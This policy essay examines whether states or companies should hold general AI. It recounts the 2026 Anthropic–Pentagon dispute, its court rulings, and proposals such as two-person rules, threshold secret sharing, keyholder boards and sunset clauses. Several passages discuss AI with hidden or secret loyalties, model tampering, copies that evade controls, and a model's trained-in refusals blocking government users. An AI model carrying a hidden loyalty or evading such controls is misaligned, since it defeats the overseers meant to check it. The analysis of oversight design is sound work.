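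A company's lack of police is much less of a safeguard when the police are its customer. The telegraph companies that handed over their traffic under SHAMROCK did not make arrests, and neither does Flock, which sells to police. A company that sells general AI to a security service supplies the means of repression without having any of the state's constitutional duties. Forethought also worries that the head of a company could use secretly loyal AI to take power without needing any police.

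Competition between AI companies lets customers leave a bad one, but it also pushes every company to release models early. And it lets a government replace a supplier that refuses to do what it asks.

The remaining objections are that companies have no mandate, answer to few people, and will do what a government wants if it pays or threatens them enough. Two events in 2026 are evidence about how few people they answer to.

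In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that he replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

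Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI holds the messages and the findings of the investigation. A company has good reasons to protect sensitive information, and working on safety doesn't excuse an employee who mishandles it. But OpenAI investigated the complaint, judged it and imposed the punishment, and no voter or legislator had any part in that. The FBI's searches under Section 702 at least had outside reviewers.

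But the comparison partly favours companies. The three researchers could argue their case in public within days, whereas an intelligence officer who did the same about a classified programme would risk prosecution.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause work on more dangerous models if its safeguards weren't ready. It argued that pausing alone while less careful rivals carried on would not make the world safer. In November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", partly because of this decision. The statement gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

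Anthropic's reasoning may well be correct. A single company's pause does little if its competitors overtake it. But Anthropic always had competitors, so if this is a good reason to drop the commitment now, it was also a good reason to doubt it from the start. A voluntary promise protects the public only for as long as the company wants to keep it, and the public had no vote on whether to end this one. A legislature can also repeal a law, but only by a vote, usually after a public debate in which opponents of the repeal can speak.

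### The Pentagon's demand

In the same month, Anthropic refused to drop two other commitments, and the US government punished the company for it. The dispute is the fullest test yet of whether an AI supplier can refuse a state's demands. Most of the facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin treated nearly all of them as undisputed.

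US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's language model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years to bring AI into the Defense Department. That autumn they began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

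Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions. It already let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to carry out offensive cyber operations. It held out on two uses:

- mass surveillance of Americans
- lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system identifies a target, decides that the conditions for attack are met and launches the strike without a person's involvement.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on technical grounds. It didn't think Claude could do the job reliably yet, and a mistake could be fatal. Its objection to surveillance was partly technical, since Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and partly legal. It argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

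That second argument matters a great deal for political opponents. A use can be lawful because a legislature considered and approved it, or because the law's drafters never imagined it. An "any lawful use" clause allows both. American agencies already buy location data, for example, and a general AI could assemble it into a record of everyone who attends opposition meetings.

The restrictions were weaker in practice than one might assume from the argument over them, because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not alter a model or shut it down once it was running on the department's systems. If officials had signed the restrictions and then ignored them, Anthropic would probably never have known. Its real power was to decide whether to sign and whether to supply the next model.

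### The deadline and the punishment

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said the Pentagon had plenty of other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might compel it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence.

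These two threats contradict each other, since one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other implies that it is essential. They still work together against an unwilling company, which would be ruined for refusing under the first and forced to comply under the second.

On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and added that nobody who did business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic.

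Hours after that, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff.

Few suppliers would do what Anthropic did, because a company that can afford to lose a government contract may not be able to afford the government's retaliation. The agreement Anthropic stood to lose was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone, because contractors and other customers would drop it too. Even if "several" means only two, that loss would be about 20 times the contract's annual value.

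The formal paperwork followed on March 3 and 4. It relied on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, described Claude as "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

### Two laws, two courts

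Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two separate courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A measure of 2010 on Pentagon purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotaging or otherwise subverting a national security system | Sabotaging or "otherwise manipulat[ing]" an information technology product |
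| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, which alone can review these decisions |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the Pentagon, by 2–1 |
| Unlawful retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

Lin blocked the measures before her with a preliminary injunction in March and struck them down in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment. The evidence included Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown because Anthropic was "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth's complaint about the company's arrogance and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin wrote that national security is not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". When she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional,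 the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

She also held that the government had acted without giving Anthropic a fair hearing, and that the company did not meet the definition in section 3252. Congress wrote that law to stop enemies from slipping malicious code into military systems, which is quite different from a company openly insisting on a contract term. The Pentagon had also skipped some of the law's safeguards. It did not tell Congress what milder measures it had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the intelligence official named in the rules. By the time of the ruling, the government had stopped defending Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic and had conceded that no statute authorised it.

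Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded the president's powers. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude at any time and buy from another company.

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached nearly the opposite result on the other designation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into its models. Those restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing important operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters'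 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The majority's key step was to read the 2018 law as not requiring bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean only operating or controlling a product skilfully, and "deny" to mean only declining to allow a function. The law then turns on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company that builds refusals into its model is a supply chain risk even if it announces them in advance and has excellent reasons for them.

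Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She argued that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" and at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that the majority's reading makes any contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable. At the hearing in May, she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. George H.W. Bush, a Republican president, appointed Henderson, so the disagreement doesn't simply follow party lines.

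### Why the rulings differ

The different wording of the laws explains much of the conflict. A stubborn supplier fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, which are much harder to justify than an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

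The D.C. Circuit and Lin still disagree about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI. Lin concluded that the contract dispute alone would not have led to the punishment. Anthropic had kept the same two restrictions for about two years while officials praised its work and gave it a top-secret clearance. Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public.

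The two courts also weighed the same incidents differently. In 2025, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The disagreement over a military operation began when an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use while talking to a software vendor. Amodei then confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Lin considered these incidents weak grounds for suspecting sabotage. Katsas and Rao, who did not require a suspicion of sabotage, saw them as reasons to doubt that Claude would work when the military needed it.

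An excluded supplier can wait a long time for a court to rule. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military AI purchases during a war. After Lin's injunction in March, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. Winning in one court did little to get Anthropic back into the Pentagon while the second designation remained in force.

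On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The court had not ruled on the request by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the full court could still reach the same result after a rehearing. In the San Francisco case, the government had appealed against the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

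### Whether a supplier may refuse

Hegseth's principle was that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". That principle deserves more sympathy than his methods. A company that can forbid a lawful military operation is making defence policy, and voters cannot remove it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December meeting that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but a general would understandably dislike having to make that call during a missile attack. A company could also object to military uses only when its leaders dislike the party in power.

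The opposing principle is that a supplier may decline to take part in mass surveillance. Guariglia (2026) defends it in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which filed briefs supporting Anthropic. People and companies ordinarily choose whom they work for, and the government usually can't treat a refusal as an attack.

The two principles are compatible up to a point. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. That would let the government carry out its decisions without requiring Anthropic to help. The principles conflict when the government wants to punish the refusal, or when no other supplier exists. If only one company could build a system the military badly needed, its refusal really would be a veto, and the argument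 for compelling it would be much stronger.

Neither ruling settles how far the right to refuse goes. Guariglia points out that Lin left open whether a company's choices about how its technology is used are themselves protected speech. Her First Amendment ruling protects Anthropic because it criticised the government publicly. A company that quietly turned down a surveillance contract might have a weaker claim, so companies that want to refuse have an incentive to do so publicly. The D.C. Circuit's ruling also makes contract terms riskier for everyone. Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

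The dispute was a test with mixed results. Anthropic refused and survived, but it had the advantage of a product the government still wanted. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on its new model, Mythos, and the NSA had reportedly begun to use it. A smaller company with one large public customer would have been much worse off. The refusal also didn't stop the Pentagon from getting a capable model from another supplier. Supplier refusal can help by slowing a government down and making a dispute public, but it blocks a use of AI only if all the capable suppliers refuse.

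Exempting the state from a limit on general AI would weaken even a supplier's ability to refuse the government. If the law let only the state have general AI, a company that built it would have one lawful customer. Losing that customer would put it out of business, so the government wouldn't need to get other contractors to boycott the company. If the state built the system in its own laboratory, only employees could refuse.

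### One state project, several holders or none

Governments could let several competitors have general AI, or let nobody have it, instead of choosing between a state and a company as its sole custodian.

Centralising development in one state project has advantages. It leaves fewer places to guard and inspect, and one set of safety rules applies to all the work. A single project can also pause without a domestic competitor overtaking it, which removes the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its own commitments. Foreign competitors would remain, and a large state project might well alarm them into moving faster.

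The same arrangement has political drawbacks. Whoever controls the executive would have exclusive access to the system, and so would whoever wins the next election, however different they are. Employees would lose much of their independence and be slower to object, because a researcher dismissed by OpenAI can join a rival or start a company, but one dismissed from the only lawful project in the country would lose their career. There would also be no other laboratory with a comparable system that could notice when the government's model had a flaw or a hidden loyalty.

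Whether several holders are safer than one depends on how the harm happens. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance every year of losing its model to thieves, independently of the others. Over ten years, one holder has an 18% chance of a theft, while five holders have a 64% chance of at least one theft between them. Since a single theft could cause a disaster, fewer holders are safer against theft. A state with good security might also lower the 2%.

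Having more holders can, by contrast, lower the risk of political domination. Suppose one of the five holders tries to use its system to take power, and each of the other four has a 50% chance of failing to resist. If those chances are independent, all four fail only about 6% of the time. If there is only one holder, nobody else has a comparable system to resist with.

That calculation assumes the five American companies are independent, which they are not if one president can threaten them all. The Pentagon wanted the same clause in all of its AI contracts, and the punishment of one supplier also warned the rest. If the other four holders all gave way to the same pressure, they would fail together about half the time rather than 6% of the time. Competing companies protect against each other's ambitions, but much less against the government that regulates and pays them. They also race each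 other commercially, which a state project would avoid.

A ban on general AI for everyone, including states, would reduce the most dangers. Incumbents could not use it against the opposition, company heads could not use it to take power, and thieves could not steal it. But the ban would also give up everything useful that general AI could do. Governments would keep their narrow tools and gain enforcement powers, which Scher and colleagues admit could be misused.

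A total ban on general AI would fail worst if one security service secretly kept a copy while every company and every foreign state complied. That service would have exclusive access and, unlike with an exemption, the public wouldn't know. Inspectors can look for a large training run, but a finished model fits on a few storage drives and takes far less hardware to run than to train. A total ban would therefore be most convincing before anyone had built general AI, because afterwards it would rely on governments to delete what they already had.

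The state is the worse custodian when the concern is political targeting, because only the state combines the power to arrest people, the power to classify information and an incumbent who could lose office. Companies are less dangerous to opponents mainly because they can't arrest people or classify information themselves, and that advantage shrinks each time they sell AI to a body that can. Someone who worries most about theft of the AI could still reasonably prefer a state project, but would then need a way to stop the people in charge from using it without anyone else's agreement.

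## Two-person rules and multi-party control

The simplest way to stop one person from misusing a general AI system is a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to approve an action before it can happen. The FBI adopted a similar rule when it required staff to get a lawyer's approval for large batches of Section 702 searches. After that, an analyst who wanted to look up 19,000 campaign donors had to convince at least one other person that there was a good reason.

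A two-person rule guards against a rogue or careless individual but does very little against a united leadership. If the FBI's director wanted a search that an analyst and a lawyer had to approve, both might well sign. Multi-party control divides authority among independent institutions or political parties, so none can act alone. The number of approvers matters less than who chooses them and who can punish them. Ten officials who all owe their jobs to the president may offer less protection than two people who answer to rival parties.

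### Institutions and parties

Multi-party control might require agreement among institutions, such as a security agency, a court and the data protection regulator, or between the governing party and the largest opposition party. Institutions have expertise, legal duties and some pride in their own authority. But an incumbent who fills vacancies for several years can end up controlling all of them, and the arrangement would still look independent on paper. An opposition party is harder to capture and has an obvious motive to refuse abuse aimed at itself.

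Party approval has problems too. If investigators want to run the AI on bank records that suggest an opposition candidate took bribes, the opposition's keyholder (a person whose approval the system needs) could block a proper investigation or warn the candidate, so a judge would be a better choice to approve the request. Parties also protect themselves better than they protect outsiders. Under presidents of both main parties, the FBI spied on the Socialist Workers Party and investigated the NAACP. Democratic and Republican keyholders in the 1960s might have approved both.

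It therefore makes sense to have political parties approve general rules, such as which kinds of work the AI may do, and courts approve requests about particular people. The opposition would also have to choose its own keyholder, since an incumbent would pick the opposition's most cooperative member.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear weapons have the best-documented two-person rules. The U.S. Air Force (2020) describes its "two-person concept" as a way to minimise and detect opportunities for "a lone individual" to do something wrong with a weapon. Both people must pass a reliability programme, know the safety requirements of the task and be able to spot a wrong act promptly, such as sabotage during maintenance.

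Minuteman III missiles have several layers of protection, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023):

- Two officers are on duty in each launch control centre, and both must authenticate an order before they start a launch.
- No individual or courier team may handle a combination of codes that would be enough to launch a weapon.
- At least two launch centres normally monitor each missile, and each can block a launch. If a single centre sends a launch command, a timer of at least 30 minutes gives the others time to block it.
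- If only one centre can still monitor the missiles, its crew normally has to give up the launch codes and keep only the code for blocking.

All of these rules bind the people who carry out a launch. When the two officers authenticate an order, they confirm that it is genuine without judging whether it is wise. The president needs nobody's agreement to give the order, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officers have a duty to obey only legal orders, but the service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultations and a changed order more often than to a refusal. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* notes that practically every nuclear-armed state seems to give the decision to one head of state.

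War on the Rocks explains this as a difference between authority and ability. Heads of state have the authority to order a launch, while crews far below them have the ability to carry it out. The two-person rule divides the ability, so the weapons are more likely to be used only when the proper authority orders it. The rule therefore strengthens the president's control. If a government copied it for general AI, it would stop a technician from running a private search on an ex-wife, and it would help the incumbent keep anyone else from using the system. The two operators could also refuse an abusive order, but only if they recognised it as abusive.

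Even that chance depends on people still doing the job. A US law of December 2024, reproduced by CustomsMobile, makes it national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The policy does not cover how the president reaches those decisions.

The US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began as a restraint on the military, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025). Harry Truman played little part in the order to bomb Hiroshima. On August 10, 1945, the day after Nagasaki, the Army's chief of staff wrote that the next bomb was not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President". In 1948 Truman said he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. The usual argument for sole authority today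 is that it lets the president launch quickly, which is nearly the opposite of Truman's reason. A rule that only the president may authorise general AI could also begin as a sensible restraint on generals and agency heads, but it would leave the president's own use unchecked.

The United States also briefly had something closer to multi-party control. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised that neither country would use atomic weapons against a third without the other's consent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 voided the agreement. When the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked for a written promise of consultation in 1950, Truman agreed only to say that he wished to keep Attlee informed. By 1962 the two countries were telling their NATO allies that they intended to consult them "if time permits". Forethought suggests an agreement like Quebec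 as a model for how countries could share decisions about AI. But the Quebec Agreement lasted only about three years, and Britain couldn't enforce it, because the United States was physically able to use its bombs without British approval.

### Threshold approval and secret sharing

Threshold approval requires at least *k* of *n* keyholders to authorise an action. If the threshold is three of five, legitimate actions can still go ahead when two keyholders are ill, unreachable or unwilling to approve them.

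If the threshold exists only in a statute, the people who run the system can ignore it, as the United States could ignore Britain. Secret sharing makes that much harder. Engineers encrypt the model's files so that nobody can run the model without a secret key, then split the key into five shares. Any three shares can rebuild the key, and any two reveal nothing about it.

Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019), in *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, show how this works with a toy key, a number from 0 to 10. The arithmetic wraps round at 11, much as a clock wraps round at 12, so 23 becomes 1. In their example the key is 6. The person splitting it picks two random numbers, 9 and 8, and writes the formula

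p(x) = 6 + 9x + 8x² (mod 11)

At x = 0 the formula gives the key. The five keyholders receive its values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 1, 1, 6, 5 and 9. Two points fix a straight line, and three points fix a curve of this kind, so any three keyholders can work out the whole formula and read off the key. For the first three keyholders, the calculation simplifies to

key = 3 × (first share) − 3 × (second share) + (third share)

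which gives 3 − 3 + 6 = 6. If only the first two cooperate, they know that the key is 3 − 3 plus the third share. But the third share could be any number from 0 to 10, so every possible key is still equally likely and they have learned nothing. A real key is far too long for anyone to guess.

Whoever rebuilds the key could keep it and never need the keyholders again. Threshold cryptography avoids this. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that the keyholders' computers each do part of the calculation with their own share, so the key does not have to be reconstructed. The computers can also generate the key jointly, so no one ever has all of it. The technology is still maturing, and NIST (2026) was inviting researchers to submit such schemes in January. Brandão and colleagues warn that a threshold does not by itself make a system more secure, since extra devices and connections give attackers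 more targets.

### Three of five in numbers

Suppose an incumbent asks to use the AI on the opposition, and each of five keyholders independently approves with probability 0.2. The request passes if three, four or five approve:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.12%
- exactly four: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.64%
- all five: 0.2⁵ = 0.03%

Suppose an improper request needs approval from three of five keyholders, and each independently approves it with probability 0.2. The request passes about 5.8% of the time, compared with 20% if there is a single keyholder. Now suppose the incumbent has appointed three of the five, and each of those three approves with probability 0.9. The request then passes about 82% of the time, even though the other two keyholders are as careful as before, because the three appointees can usually approve it without them.

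| Request | Three of five must approve | Four of five must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive; each approves with probability 0.2 | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| Abusive; three appointees approve with probability 0.9, the other two with 0.2 | 82% | 27% |
| Proper; each approves with probability 0.95 | 99.9% | 97.7% |

If four of the five keyholders must approve a request, the incumbent's three appointees always need at least one other vote. However, the keyholders would then block about one proper request in 44, compared with roughly one in 860 when only three must approve. That seems acceptable for decisions about political data, though perhaps not for routine work. In general, the threshold should be higher than the number of keyholders that any one side can choose.

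A list of keyholders can look balanced and still fail that test. Suppose the five are the agency that runs the AI, a judge, the data protection regulator, a nominee of the governing party and a nominee of the largest opposition party. The incumbent controls the agency and the governing party's nominee from the start, and needs only to appoint a friendly regulator to control three of the five.

### What the keyholders would approve

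Keyholders could control a general AI system at several points, and each leaves a different gap:

| Decision | Abuse that a refusal could stop | Abuse that it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Building one that obeys only the leader | Any misuse of a finished model |
| Access for an agency or person | Handing the system to the president's campaign staff | Misuse by an agency that already has access |
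| A class of use, such as cyber-defence | Adding domestic politics to the list | A political task that officials describe as cyber-defence |
| A single task | Searching only the opposition's tax returns | Very little, if the keyholders read every request properly |

Requiring approval for each task would catch the most misuse, but there would be too many tasks. If an agency ran 10,000 tasks a day and three people spent two minutes on each, the approvals would take 1,000 hours a day, or the full working time of 125 people. Hiring them would restore some of the human staff that the AI replaced, but few governments would pay for it, and people who approve tasks all day soon stop reading them.

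A more practical arrangement would have keyholders approve training, access and classes of use, and approve individual tasks only when they single out people or organisations by name or political affiliation. Auditors could check a random sample of the other tasks. Someone would still have to decide which tasks need individual approval, and the agency shouldn't rely only on its own software for that.

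These controls protect only the encrypted copy of the model. If an engineer keeps a copy from before the encryption, or a contractor has its own, the incumbent can use that copy without asking the keyholders. Whoever controls the data centre may also be able to copy the model while it is running, because ordinary chips need it decrypted to run it.

Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of each model just after training and storing it in several safe places. Keyholders could then tell whether someone had altered the model, for example to add a hidden loyalty. But a perfect copy has the same fingerprint, so checking it wouldn't reveal that a copy existed. Inspectors might have more success monitoring computing power, since a system that serves a whole government needs many chips. A copy that only read the messages of a few hundred opponents would need far fewer and might escape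 notice.

### Distributed command of military AI

Forethought also wants to prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup, and it describes two ways to do this. The first keeps the existing chain of command and puts each junior officer in charge of a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general who wanted to use a large force would need the cooperation of many human subordinates. The second lets large groups of weapons act together, but only after several people approve their orders. Bigger changes to the weapons' objectives could require more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

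The first design roughly preserves the present check on coups, with all its weaknesses. A hundred officers could still give in together, as in Naunihal Singh's account of coups, but they would all know about the order, and some might tell the press. Under the second design, fewer people need to know, and if they are all senior officers chosen by the president, the court is the only approver outside the executive. The court's veto would have little effect if the weapons could be used before it ruled.

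Forethought is unsure which specific rules would work best. More speculatively, it suggests forbidding fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could deal with an insurrection at home. It also wants an off-switch that people control directly and that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

Political targeting needs no weapons, so distributing military command does little to prevent it. For AI with strong political and strategic skills, Forethought instead proposes sharing access. Ideally the public would have it too, but if that were too dangerous, auditors, legislators from several parties and other trusted people should get the same access as the head of state. This gives the opposition a comparable tool, but not a veto over the government's use of its own. Shared access and a veto would work well together, because an opposition keyholder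 with a general AI could much more easily work out what a complicated request would do.

### A board with binding authority

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes how a board could oversee a single US government project to build general AI, but takes no position on whether such a project should exist. The board would consist mainly of civilian technical experts. Congress would give it binding authority over training large models at new levels of computing power, and over using finished models for specified kinds of research inside the project.

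Before each major step, the project's technical staff would have to make an evidence-based case that going ahead was safe. These steps would include starting training, using the model internally, and giving it access to more systems, data or computing power. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing the new board's members much as the United States does for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The safety board can only make recommendations, which the Energy Department must answer but can reject. The new board would have the power to stop the project, more like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

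A limit of three members from one party would allow the situation in the worked example, where three loyal members of a five-member board could pass anything that needed a simple majority. If a supermajority meant four votes, they would need someone from outside the party, and the chance of an abusive request passing would fall from 82% to 27%. Hastings-Woodhouse would allow simple majorities for lower-risk, reversible decisions, so a lot would depend on who judged which decisions were reversible. Party membership is also only a rough guide to loyalty, since a president could nominate a friendly independent.

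The board's narrow remit is a bigger gap in its protection of political opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board as far as possible to technical safety and leave strategic uses of AI to others, partly to avoid giving the board itself too much power. Her proposal doesn't cover the danger of concentrated power in a state project. A model that searched the opposition's tax returns exactly as its operators intended could pass every test the board applied. She lists internal power grabs among the crises that a separate geopolitics division should prepare for, but that division would have no veto. Protecting opponents would require another body, with different members and authority over how the government uses the finished system.

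### Delay, routine approval and collusion

Getting several people to agree takes longer than having one person give an order. In a missile attack, the US president might have less than ten minutes to decide, by some estimates that the Congressional Research Service cites, which is too little time to convene a board. But most uses of general AI against a government's own citizens are not urgent. A search of tax returns, for example, can wait a few days. Cyber-defence sometimes can't wait, so keyholders could approve it in advance as a class of use and check the logs later.

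Threshold approval also works better than unanimity when keyholders are absent. If each of five keyholders has a 90% chance of answering within an hour, at least three will answer 99% of the time, but all five will answer only 59%.

Emergency exceptions are more dangerous than ordinary delay. When an official must consult others only "if time permits," that same official decides whether there is time. The Air Force's missile rules are a better model because they let commanders depart from many rules in an emergency, but never let them fire a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order. An emergency clause for general AI could similarly let officials use it to defend the power grid without approval, but never to search for people by their politics.

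It also helps to make a training run easier to stop than to start. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a run at once, require senior approval to extend the pause beyond an hour, and leave the final decision to the board. She accepts that someone could abuse this power to sabotage the project, but thinks the approval requirement would reduce the risk.

Over time, keyholders may start approving requests out of habit, as the analysts who checked Lavender's targets reportedly did. If each keyholder's chance of approving an abusive request rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the chance that at least three of five would approve it would rise from 5.8% to 68%. Once each keyholder is more likely than not to approve an abusive request, a majority threshold makes the group even more likely to approve it than any one of them.

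An incumbent can also get an abusive request approved by resubmitting it. If the keyholders judged the same request afresh 12 times, it would have a 51% chance of passing at least once. They should therefore record refusals and demand new grounds before they reconsider a request. They also need staff who can tell what a request would do. An agency might ask to run "fraud analysis" on a list of 500 organisations, and only someone who examined the list would see that most of them were critics of the government.

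The calculations assume that keyholders decide independently, which may not be true even if they don't collude. If all five rely on the same secret briefing from the security service, they may all believe it or all doubt it. In the extreme case, where they always vote the same way, an abusive request passes 20% of the time instead of 5.8%, the same as with a single keyholder. Keyholders need their own sources of information, including the right to question the agency's staff without its managers present.

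Keyholders can also make deals. An opposition leader might approve the surveillance of a small rival party in return for a favour, which would benefit both main parties. The incumbent could also put pressure on keyholders it has no power to dismiss. The agency asking for approval might already hold a keyholder's messages and bank records, and a general AI could search them for something embarrassing. The FBI tried to pressure Martin Luther King Jr. with embarrassing material from its surveillance of him. Any search of a keyholder's own data should need a judge's approval, and the keyholder's party should have its own way to check the agency's logs.

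## Sunset clauses and the lapse of Section 702

Keyholders who have approved a government's use of general AI for years may stop asking whether the government should have the system at all. A sunset clause ends a legal power on a set date unless lawmakers vote to renew it, so the legislature has to answer that question.

With a sunset clause, a power's supporters have to win a vote to keep it. If the US Congress gives the president a permanent power and later tries to repeal it, the president can veto the repeal. Opponents then need two-thirds of both chambers, which is 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators when everybody votes. If the power has a sunset clause, opponents can end it by blocking its renewal with 218 representatives or 41 senators, since most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster.

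A sunset clause constrains a government much less when it has a majority in parliament. In 1974, after bombs killed 21 people in two Birmingham pubs, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which was due to expire after six months. Labour and Conservative governments kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law, the Terrorism Act 2000, replaced it.

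A review clause is weaker than a sunset clause because the law stays in force whatever the review finds. The EU's AI Act has a review clause, which requires the European Commission to evaluate the Act at intervals. The executive often decides when temporary emergency powers end. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and later presidents extended it for decades by publishing a notice each year.

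### Eight expiry dates

In 2008, Congress enacted Section 702, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Defense One's *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday* (2026) explains that the law gave a legal basis to parts of Stellarwind, a secret programme that the Bush administration started after the September 11 attacks. Section 702 had an expiry date from the start, and Congress set a new one with each renewal.

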